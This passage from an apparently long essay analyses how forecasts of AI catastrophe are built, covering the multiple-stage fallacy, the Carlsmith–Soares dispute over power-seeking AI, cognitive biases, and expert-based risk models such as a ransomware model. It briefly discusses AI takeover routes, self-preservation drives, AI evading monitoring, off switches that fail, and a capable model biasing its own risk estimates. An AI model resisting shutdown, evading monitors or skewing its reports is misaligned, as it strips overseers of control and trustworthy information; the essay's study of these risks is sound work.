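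Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of an AI takeover, considers this a case of the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, describes the pattern. Somebody lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. The trouble is that one can do this to almost any outcome, including ones that then happen. The entry blames three main errors:

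- People don't condition enough on the earlier stages. To judge the fifth stage, a forecaster should picture a world in which Trump has already won four. Silver was probably still picturing the world of August 2015.
- People avoid probabilities near 100 percent, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Enough middling answers will drive any product towards zero.
- People forget that the outcome can happen without one of the stages. Trump gathered enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight left for him to win.

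A sceptic who wants a low number will also be tempted to keep adding stages.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 percent was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital allows that a low advance estimate may have been reasonable. Better evidence comes from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's reasoning he had a 25 percent chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Using the markets' figure for those two stages would have raised the original estimate from 1.6 to 4.7 percent.

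An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 20 percent chance of being a strong campaigner, who passes each stage 90 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance of being a weak one, who passes each stage 40 percent of the time. Before the race starts, his chance of passing any particular stage is 50 percent. But each stage he passes is evidence that he is strong, just as a first infant death in Campbell and colleagues' simulation was evidence of a high-risk family.

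| Stage | Chance, ignoring earlier stages | Product so far | Chance, given earlier successes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | 87% | 11% |

The correct probability is 11 percent, seven times what the forecaster gets by using 50 percent at every stage. After four successes, the candidate has a 72 percent chance of passing the last two stages, which is close to Trump's chance in the markets.

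The second error can distort the estimate nearly as much. If six links each have a 95 percent chance, the whole chain has a 74 percent chance, but a forecaster who cautiously writes 85 percent for each link gets 38 percent. The distortion is worse in longer chains. Someone who splits a 90 percent event into 24 links has to average 99.6 percent per link to get back to 90 percent, and 95 percent per link would give only 29 percent.

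Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommends that nobody use it. This judgment is too strong, because a forecaster who avoided all three errors would get the right answer from any number of stages. It is less clear whether people can avoid them.

### Did this happen to Carlsmith?

Soares thinks the length of Carlsmith's chain pushed the estimate down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he puts his own figures into the three-premise version of the argument and gets a 77 percent risk of catastrophe.

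| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure for this premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Deployed systems disempower humanity catastrophically | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | 5% | 77% | |

Soares argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worries that Carlsmith's probabilities are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". Soares's own quick answers for the six premises were 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. He had predicted that six steps would give him a lower result than three, and he takes the drop as a sign that he hadn't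 fully corrected for the fallacy either.

Carlsmith's own numbers fit this diagnosis less well. Six premises at about 61 percent each would give the same product as his six original figures. If he were simply giving middling answers to whatever he was asked, three premises at the same level would have given 23 percent. He got 5 percent again with three premises, but this is only weak evidence in his favour, since he was already used to the six-step version.

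The table shows that Soares and Carlsmith disagree most about the last premise. Their reasons have little to do with arithmetic, so they would get different totals however they calculated them. Soares thinks an AI system that could do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so a warning on that scale is unlikely. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. By his account, COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but he thinks a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme backlash, and he points to how people reacted to much smaller nuclear accidents.

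Carlsmith concedes that he had been thinking about raising the probability of his fifth premise, conditional on the earlier ones, because a world where misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one where it can permanently disempower humanity. If he underestimated how much his premises depend on each other, he plausibly did so here.

The third error can't explain much of the gap. Carlsmith doubts that more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI lies in scenarios that break one of his premises. Even if half did, including those scenarios would only double his total, and Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's original one.

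### Turning the chain around

Carlsmith tried to test his estimate by reversing the wording as well as by using fewer premises. Some people give low probabilities to any claim because they think scepticism is virtuous, so he restated the premises as reasons why the catastrophe would not happen. The 5 percent chance of catastrophe became a 95 percent chance of avoiding it.

Soares replies that this leaves the problem where it was. The reversed argument is disjunctive, since any one reason is enough for safety, and middling answers push a disjunctive total up as reliably as they push a conjunctive one down. Six independent reasons at 50 percent each would give 63 chances in 64 that at least one is true. He thinks the proper test is to write a chain for survival too, and he gives an example with three requirements:

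- humanity has at least 20 years to prepare: 50 percent;
- aligning AI is fairly easy: 75 percent;
- researchers care about alignment and are competent at it: 60 percent.

The product is 22.5 percent, which would leave a 77.5 percent chance of disaster. These aren't Soares's own estimates. He wants to show that someone trying to be modest could reach either 5 or 77.5 percent, depending on which outcome they write as a chain.

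Carlsmith answers that the second figure depends on whether survival needs all three conditions. A mediocre group of researchers might solve an easy problem, for instance, or people might manage with less than 20 years. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 40 percent chance otherwise, the probability of survival is 53.5 percent, more than twice the product. A catastrophe chain that leaves out alternative routes understates the probability in the same way, so a survival chain is a useful comparison only if its author is just as careful about which conditions are necessary.

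Lifland, the reviewer who put the risk from Carlsmith's argument at 30 percent, criticized the framing for a related reason. Lifland wanted forecasters to ask how humanity could reach a "win condition", the term strategy board game players use for a position from which they would be confident of winning. Here, it would be a position in which nobody is likely to deploy an AI system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask whether some particular system or group of systems will take over. Readers can easily forget how many companies and governments might deploy such a system, and very high probabilities can seem overconfident even when the number of actors justifies them.

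Carlsmith agreed that such a position matters and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought asking about good outcomes in general would bring in misuse, disappointing futures and dangers unrelated to AI, which his report wasn't about. Lifland accepted some of this but still wanted to know which positions would be stable.

Lifland's figures for the six premises were 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent. He gave the first premise the same 65 percent as Carlsmith, but his overall estimate was six times as high, so a six-step chain doesn't have to produce a low estimate.

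Carlsmith's more general defence is that a forecaster who refuses to break a claim into parts may not notice how many things it requires. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In his view, arguments differ in how conjunctive they are, and the skill is to divide each one where it naturally divides. If a hidden factor affects several stages, the forecaster should make it a premise. For Silver, that might have meant asking directly how likely Trump was to be a very good campaigner, as in the invented example above. For AI, Carlsmith suggests factors such as how fast AI improves and how competent governments are.

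### Why a single story can seem too likely

A forecaster who doesn't multiply has to judge the whole chain at once, and people tend to get this wrong in the other direction. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets for *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). The bets included these three, with each marble going back into the bag after a draw:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
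|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 90% red, seven times in a row | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the seven-in-a-row bet to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet with seven tries, so they chose the worse bet both times. They seem to start from the chance of success on each of the seven draws, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little from it. They therefore overestimate the probability of conjunctive events and underestimate that of disjunctive ones.

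This bias can make people worry too much or too little about AI. They tend to overestimate the chance of a takeover if it needs many steps, and the chance of survival if that needs many safeguards to work. A developer whose safety plan has seven steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, may feel confident even though the plan is more likely than not to fail.

People can even judge a detailed event more likely than a simpler event that includes it, although it can't be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the *conjunction fallacy*. Their best-known test describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and was deeply concerned about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist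 bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose the second answer because it sounds more like her.

Statistical training helped in one version of this test. When people rated the two statements on a scale, 82 percent of one group of students made the error, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Expertise in the subject seems to help less. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors lists of symptoms that a patient might have. Among the doctors whose lists included both an unusual symptom alone and that symptom together with a typical one, an average of 91 percent ranked the pair as more likely.

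The most relevant experiment for AI forecasts took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the effect of very high answers) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, so the second group rated the more demanding outcome more than three times as likely.

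The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in another question, where 58 percent of students thought a man was more likely to be both over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 percent when the question gave the age of a different, unrelated man.

These results show that the answers were inconsistent, but not which ones were wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the risk, or the others may have underestimated it because they didn't think of the most likely cause. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is possible, but warn against using them as the main way to judge its probability. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies this warning to futurists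 who add details to their predictions. Detailed stories can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, whether they describe AI catastrophe, as Barak's hot mess and Critch and Russell's production web do, or people defeating a rogue AI.

### What a list leaves out, and what it exaggerates

Separating the routes should help with events that people can't easily imagine, but the choice of routes also affects the answer. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with trees for the event "a car fails to start". They used trees with four to eight branches and varied three features of their structure.

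The main results in *Fault Trees* were:

- People were quite insensitive to what the tree left out.
- Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.
- Presenting one branch as two made that cause seem more important.

Suppose a full fault tree has seven branches, and people give 10 percent to "all other problems". If someone removes three branches that people had given a total of 30 percent, "all other problems" should rise to 40 percent, because it now includes the causes on those branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994) describe in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* how only part of the missing probability moves to "all other problems". They tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure what each branch covers, and that people trust whoever drew the tree.

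A list of AI dangers can mislead in the same way. A forecaster who leaves out gradual disempowerment and adds a line for "other routes" will probably give that line too low a probability. The car is also an easy case, since mechanics know most of the reasons a car won't start.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a broader explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" means the same as "death from an accident", but the longer version will generally seem more probable, which is called the *unpacking effect*. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less probable.

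*Support Theory* holds that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to about 100 percent, but that when people divide an event into several parts and judge each separately, the parts tend to add up to more than the whole. For example, a forecaster might give AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance as a single question, then give takeover 6 percent, bioweapon misuse 4, war 4 and gradual disempowerment 3, which add up to 17 percent. Overlap between the routes could explain some of the excess, but if the routes were independent, the total would still be about 16 percent, and the forecaster would have either exaggerated the parts or underestimated the whole.

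The excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. AI forecasts are likely to show the larger excess, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and forecasters must judge probabilities instead.

### How all of these can be true

Bar-Hillel's subjects underestimated disjunctive events, while the unpacking effect leads people to overestimate them. These results are compatible because the errors arise at different steps. Bar-Hillel's subjects could see the chance of each draw but misjudged how the draws combined. People who add up a list of routes do that step correctly, but they may misjudge the chance of each route.

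The same distinction applies to chains. People who judge a takeover story as a whole may overestimate its probability because they don't allow enough for the number of steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps accounts for all of them, but the estimate will be too low if each step was given too low a probability.

Long chains and long lists may also affect estimates through the same psychological mechanism. According to support theory, an outcome seems more probable when the ways it could happen are spelled out. Carlsmith's catastrophe is avoided if any of his six premises is false, so listing them should make safety seem more probable, while listing routes to disaster should make disaster seem more probable. This is an inference, because the experiments were about cars, accidents and other ordinary events, but it would explain why people who use the two kinds of model can each suspect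 the other of bias.

| What the forecaster does | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Judges one detailed story as a whole | Too high |
| Multiplies many cautious probabilities | Too low |
| Judges by intuition whether any of several unlikely things will happen | Too low |
| Adds up separate estimates for a long list of routes | Too high |
| Uses a short list with a line for everything else | Too low |

The biases won't reliably cancel out. A forecaster could give a vivid takeover story too much probability and still leave out a duller route that matters more.

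### Does breaking up a forecast make it more accurate?

Neither side in the argument over the multiple-stage fallacy has much evidence about accuracy. Yudkowsky's two main examples are Silver's forecast and a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) replies to the charge that his post was an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

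He says his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote explained, and that he knew of no other path to revival likely enough to matter. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he was not a sceptic looking for a low number. But he admits that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps as vividly as if they had happened. An early version of his estimate also had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure. That looks like the unpacking effect, and he corrected the estimate.

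Kaufman thinks breaking up an estimate is usually a good idea because it makes people think through the steps. As an everyday example, he says businesses often estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, by estimating the rate for each step and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate. He gives no figures, but the claim is believable because a business can measure how many customers complete each step and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for the steps to an AI takeover.

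Two disputed forecasts and a business technique aren't enough to show whether the method helps in general, and Kaufman ends by asking for more examples. A proper test would give many forecasters the same questions, have a random half of them break each question into steps, and compare both groups' forecasts with what happened. Even then, we would learn most about events that happen often enough for us to score the forecasts.

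The superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's whole argument was five times the product of their median estimates for its premises. If long chains push estimates down, we would expect such a gap, but the use of medians could also explain it.

### Checking an estimate

Until there is better evidence, forecasters can check their own numbers for inconsistencies. The simplest way is to write down a direct estimate of the total before splitting the question into steps. If the direct estimate is 20 percent and a six-link chain gives 5 percent, the links average 61 percent and would have to average 76 percent to match the direct estimate. The forecaster can then ask which links should be raised to close that gap, or whether the direct estimate came from a story that seemed more convincing than it should have.

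The number of links shouldn't affect the total, so a forecaster can check the estimate by merging six links into three and estimating again, preferably after a few weeks or with someone who hasn't seen the first result. For each later link, the forecaster can write a short account of how the earlier ones came true, then estimate the next step assuming that account is true. If the same explanation keeps appearing in these accounts, such as a government that ignores warnings, it probably belongs in the model as a premise.

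A forecaster can test a list by splitting one route into two, or merging two into one, and seeing whether the total changes. It also helps to ask someone else for missing routes before deciding how much probability to give "anything else". If the routes add up to more than the direct estimate, even after allowing for overlap, either the route estimates or the direct estimate has to change. Scaling every route down to fit would be a mistake if the direct estimate was low only because the forecaster hadn't thought of some of them.

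Finally, the forecaster can estimate catastrophe and survival separately, and estimate each one twice, once by listing what it would require and once by listing the ways it could happen. As with Dung's upper and lower bounds, agreement between the results wouldn't prove that the answer is right. But if they are as far apart as 5 and 77.5 percent, the forecaster should find out which conditions are necessary before reporting either one.

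## Which experts are competent to judge which link?

A forecaster who models several routes has to judge whether a virus would spread, whether a government would back down in a crisis and whether an AI system is hiding its goals. Nobody is an expert on all three. This table matches the main links in each route to the people who study them. (APS systems are Carlsmith's advanced, planning and strategically aware AI systems.)

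| Route | Link | Who studies it | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1. APS systems are feasible | Machine-learning researchers | Most of the answer |
| Takeover | 2. People have strong incentives to build them | Economists | What simpler tools could do instead |
| Takeover | 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | Machine-learning researchers | Most of the answer |
| Takeover | 4. They do over $1 trillion of damage | Specialists in security, accidents and regulation | How systems behave without supervision |
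| Takeover | 5. They permanently disempower humanity | Military strategists, political scientists | How capable the systems are |
| Takeover | 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Moral philosophers | What goals the systems might have |
| Bioweapon misuse | Somebody wants to cause an epidemic | Terrorism researchers | Very little |
| Bioweapon misuse | AI helps them make the agent | Biologists, people who test AI models | What the models can do and whether safeguards work |
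| Bioweapon misuse | It spreads and nobody contains it | Epidemiologists, public health specialists | Very little |
| Conflict | A crisis escalates | International relations scholars, nuclear strategists | What advice AI gives leaders |
| Conflict | Society never recovers | Food and climate scientists, historians | Very little |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces human work | Labour economists | Which tasks AI can do |
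| Gradual disempowerment | People lose their political influence for good | Political scientists, historians | Very little |

Machine-learning researchers are best qualified to judge Carlsmith's first and third premises. If they proved both, his original estimate would rise from 5 to 20 percent, and the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise from 0.2 to about 0.45 percent. Carlsmith's estimate would then be about 44 times the superforecasters', up from 25 times, because they were already more confident than he was in those two premises. The remaining disagreement would be mostly about how people respond to an emergency, which machine-learning research doesn't cover.

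AI researchers also have no special authority on the sixth premise, which is largely ethical. Moral philosophers know the arguments better, but they disagree with each other. Forecasters should therefore state the value judgement behind the probability they assign to this premise, instead of treating that probability as something an expert could look up.

In a conjunctive model, experts in any one discipline could in principle bring the estimate close to zero. If machine-learning researchers showed that safe AI is easy to build, Carlsmith's third premise would fail, whatever military strategists thought of the fifth. In a model with several routes, no single discipline can do this, because the same discovery would leave the other routes open. Showing that the total risk is low means ruling out every route, and that takes most of the experts in the table.

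### How far does AI expertise reach?

AI researchers' knowledge is relevant to every route, because every route depends on capable AI, but it gives them only part of each answer. The risk from a route is the chance that AI reaches some level of ability, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. If researchers raised their estimate of the first number from 50 percent to 100, the estimated risk from every route would double. The second number might be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and they have no special way of telling which. Similarly, physicists in 1945 could calculate the force of a nuclear explosion, but this didn't tell them whether the United States and the Soviet Union would fight.

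The first number should not stand in for both, even though it is the one that AI companies can measure. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the companies' rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, based their cyber thresholds on what a model can do. Meta started from harmful outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a well-defended company, and worked back to the abilities an attacker would need. Meta's approach makes it clearer that somebody also has to know about attackers and their targets.

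AI expertise doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about alignment, either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

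One of the safety ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Carlsmith's argument starts from a version of this idea, but 63 percent of the respondents had at most heard of it. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) For *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58 percent. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to 33 percent.

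People can understand an idea without knowing its name, and 51 percent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI. But opinions did differ with familiarity. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field also tried to change respondents' minds by giving each one a short reading, chosen at random from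 four, three of which warned about AI or other technology. Opinions barely moved. This result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though a short excerpt is a weak test of whether learning about safety changes anyone's view.

The sample also limits what we can conclude. It included about ten safety researchers at most, mostly from a fellowship that Field belonged to. People with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

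The bigger limitation for a model with several routes is that the statements group all catastrophic risks together. One respondent said the main misconception about catastrophic risk is that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms". That person might call a takeover unlikely and still worry about gradual disempowerment. While 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, perhaps because they had different risks in mind for each statement.

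### Specialists who picture a world without advanced AI

Experts on epidemics or war know their own links well, but they gained their experience when AI couldn't do very much. Cybersecurity shows how quickly such experience can go out of date. Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. A specialist who assumed that sophisticated attacks need sophisticated attackers would have thought this person incapable of them. By November, Anthropic was reporting a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

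Specialists can also be wrong about their own field. Virologists overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory trial even without AI, so telling them more about AI might have made their forecasts worse.

A better remedy is to ask conditional questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts how likely an epidemic would be if AI reached a given level of ability. AI researchers can then estimate when it will reach that level. Each group answers the part closest to its expertise, but the biologists still have to understand what the described abilities would mean in a laboratory. Jackson and colleagues found that few people have both deep knowledge of a field and enough knowledge of AI, but expect understanding of AI to spread.

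### Giving each link to the right expert

Risk modellers have several ways of organising this division of labour. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. *Probabilistic risk assessment* traces the events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. For AI, assessors examine four things:

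- the system's capabilities;
- its knowledge of particular fields;
- its *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as using the internet;
- the parts of society it could harm.

Assessors trace paths forwards from the AI system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system. People who test AI can judge the beginning of a path, while people who run hospitals or power grids are better placed to judge the end. The assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, so a specialist can later object to one assumption without redoing the whole assessment.

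Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise probabilities. This is sensible, but bands get much wider when we multiply them. If each of three links has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, their product is between 0.0001 and 0.1 percent, a thousandfold range.

Some modellers avoid having to find outside experts by using only tests of AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives a model one score for misaligned motives, one for harmful capabilities and one for evading monitoring, then multiplies the three. Scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.072, so a model that can't evade monitoring counts as fairly safe even if it has harmful capabilities and misaligned motives. The product is useful for comparing models, but it isn't a 7.2 percent chance of losing control, because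 an average test score isn't the probability of an event. The formula also leaves out whether the people in charge would respond to a warning.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines that missing part. It considers multiplying the probabilities of successive steps but instead uses methods that study the organisation around the AI. One of these is *systems-theoretic process analysis*, in which the analyst maps who controls what and looks for ways that control could fail. For example, an off switch might work while the only person allowed to use it is asleep. Testing the AI wouldn't reveal this, so judging even the takeover route requires people who understand organisations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends this kind of analysis for risks with feedback loops and cascading failures. It recommends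 traditional methods for linear risks, in which it includes biological attacks.

A third approach uses a *Bayesian network*, in which each uncertain event is a node whose probabilities depend on its causes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using such networks to set thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks, with phishing as their example. A network suits a mixed group of experts because each can estimate the probabilities for a different node.

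Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI testers give a 60 percent chance that a new model can run a phishing campaign by itself. Criminologists think there is a 50 percent chance that a certain gang would start such campaigns if the model can run them, and a 10 percent chance if it can't. The overall probability that the gang starts them is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 34 percent. If new tests raise the testers' estimate from 60 to 90 percent, the overall probability rises to 46 percent, and the criminologists don't have to change their estimates.

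Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities experts must estimate for an event. An event with three such causes needs eight, one for each combination, and an event with ten needs 1,024. No panel of experts could carefully estimate that many for one event.

### A ransomware model from scenario to number

The most detailed published example of dividing a risk this way is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of cybercrime built for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. It follows *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which separates building a scenario from putting numbers on it. Cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, in which criminals break into a small company through software exposed to the internet,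 steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They break the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attacker must succeed at every step. If any one of several methods would complete a step and the attacker can try them all, the model combines them as alternatives.

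For each step, the experts estimate the chance of success given success at the previous step. These estimates are enough if an attacker can reach a step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues allow the steps to be in a different order from the real attack, in which case the estimates could miss some of the dependence between steps.

The next stage is to estimate the same factors without AI and with it. The figures without AI come from past attacks and an expert's review. For the figures with AI, Murray and colleagues use two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. An expert reads a problem, supposes that criminals have an AI that can solve it, and estimates how much each factor would change. A specialist can answer this kind of conditional question without predicting the progress of AI.

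Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering five problems for each of ten factors. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts revised their answers after a discussion led by superforecasters. One had first given a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value.

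A *Monte Carlo simulation* then turned the answers into a range of totals. It repeatedly picked an expert, drew a plausible value for each factor from that expert's answers and multiplied the values. Because each total uses one expert's answers, the method avoids the distortion that taking a separate median for each factor can cause.

Invented figures show how the multiplication works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
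|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $60 million | 3 times |

The total triples although no single factor doubles. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's share of such an increase using logarithms, because these turn multiplication into addition. In this example, the chance of success accounts for 43 percent of the increase, and the other 57 percent comes from how many people turn to crime, how often they attack and what the victims lose. Criminologists and economists may know as much about these three factors as a hacker does.

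The real estimates suggest that this matters. The experts disagreed much more about the quantities than about the probabilities, though this could be partly because a probability can't go above 100 percent. When Murray and colleagues compared the experts with an AI model playing five different specialists, the AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. If all three quantities were 70 percent too low, the total would be about 37 times too low. In the actual comparison, the estimated increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

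For the other eight scenarios, simulated specialists produced all the estimates of AI's effect, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the models showed higher expected damage when criminals had the best AI of October 2025. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They left out improvements in defence, and they suspect that the damage from an attack has rare, extreme values that experts find hard to estimate. Some error about the extremes is tolerable in an average over ordinary ransomware attacks, but it matters more in a model of existential catastrophe, where the extreme outcome is what is being estimated.

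### Who should judge how routes interact?

The specialists in the first table can estimate their own links, but someone also has to judge how events in different fields affect each other, such as whether a biological attack would make war more likely. A biologist and a nuclear strategist would each know only part of that answer.

Risk analysts are well suited to build the model's structure because they know how to look for shared causes and double counting. They also have mathematical tools such as *copulas*, which describe how quantities vary together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests these for cases such as several AI systems failing together. But a copula needs numbers, and analysts need more than mathematical skill to estimate how strongly war and AI takeover are connected.

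Generalist forecasters have more practice than specialists at turning vague evidence into probabilities, and they have no field of their own to defend. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants thought superforecasters could do as well as specialists on certain questions, while others doubted this for highly technical ones. Generalists may be better at judging interactions between routes than, say, a step in a cyberattack, because judging interactions requires broad knowledge of politics and institutions, but nobody has a track record of forecasting these interactions.

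A mixed panel seems the best choice, if its members have different jobs. Risk analysts would draw the model, specialists would estimate the links, and forecasters would question the reasoning and look for inconsistencies, much as the superforecasters did for Murray and colleagues. To estimate how the routes interact, the panel could use *cross-impact analysis*, in which experts judge how one event would change the likelihood of another. With four routes, there are 12 such questions, since each route could affect the other three. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, encourage AI companies to try this method. They more strongly recommend the *Delphi technique*, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Participants can stay anonymous, which should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

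A panel can still agree on something false. If its members learned about AI risk from the same few writers, they may all leave out the same route to catastrophe.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

In their September 2026 report, Jackson and colleagues describe the questions that 22 experts couldn't settle at a workshop. The experts came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance, and the report concentrates on misuse and some kinds of loss of control. It excludes questions specific to job losses and doesn't try to model war between AI-equipped powers. The experts best able to judge those two routes work in fields that weren't represented at the workshop.

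This bears on the first open question, how many of the possible scenarios a set of models covers. Participants thought that many current methods may give only lower bounds, because modellers can work through only a few scenarios in detail. A lower bound can help compare two safety measures, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release. Cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attack steps, but according to Jackson and colleagues, nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

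The participants also disagreed about how finely to divide each scenario. More steps let a modeller put each question to a narrower specialist, but every step needs evidence, which may not exist. Some participants thought very detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy. A sensible rule would be to stop dividing a link when no expert knows more about its parts than about the whole.

One response to the shortage of experts is to use AI in their place, as Murray and colleagues did. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable model might also bias its answers if it recognised what they were for. Jackson and colleagues don't reject the idea, but they want humans to supervise it and more research to check it against known results.

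Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check against, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Modellers can still test parts of a chain, as the laboratory trial with beginners did. Like NASA, Jackson and colleagues recommend varying the uncertain numbers. They also suggest keeping a list of assumptions so that modellers know which ones to review when a new AI model or kind of attack appears.

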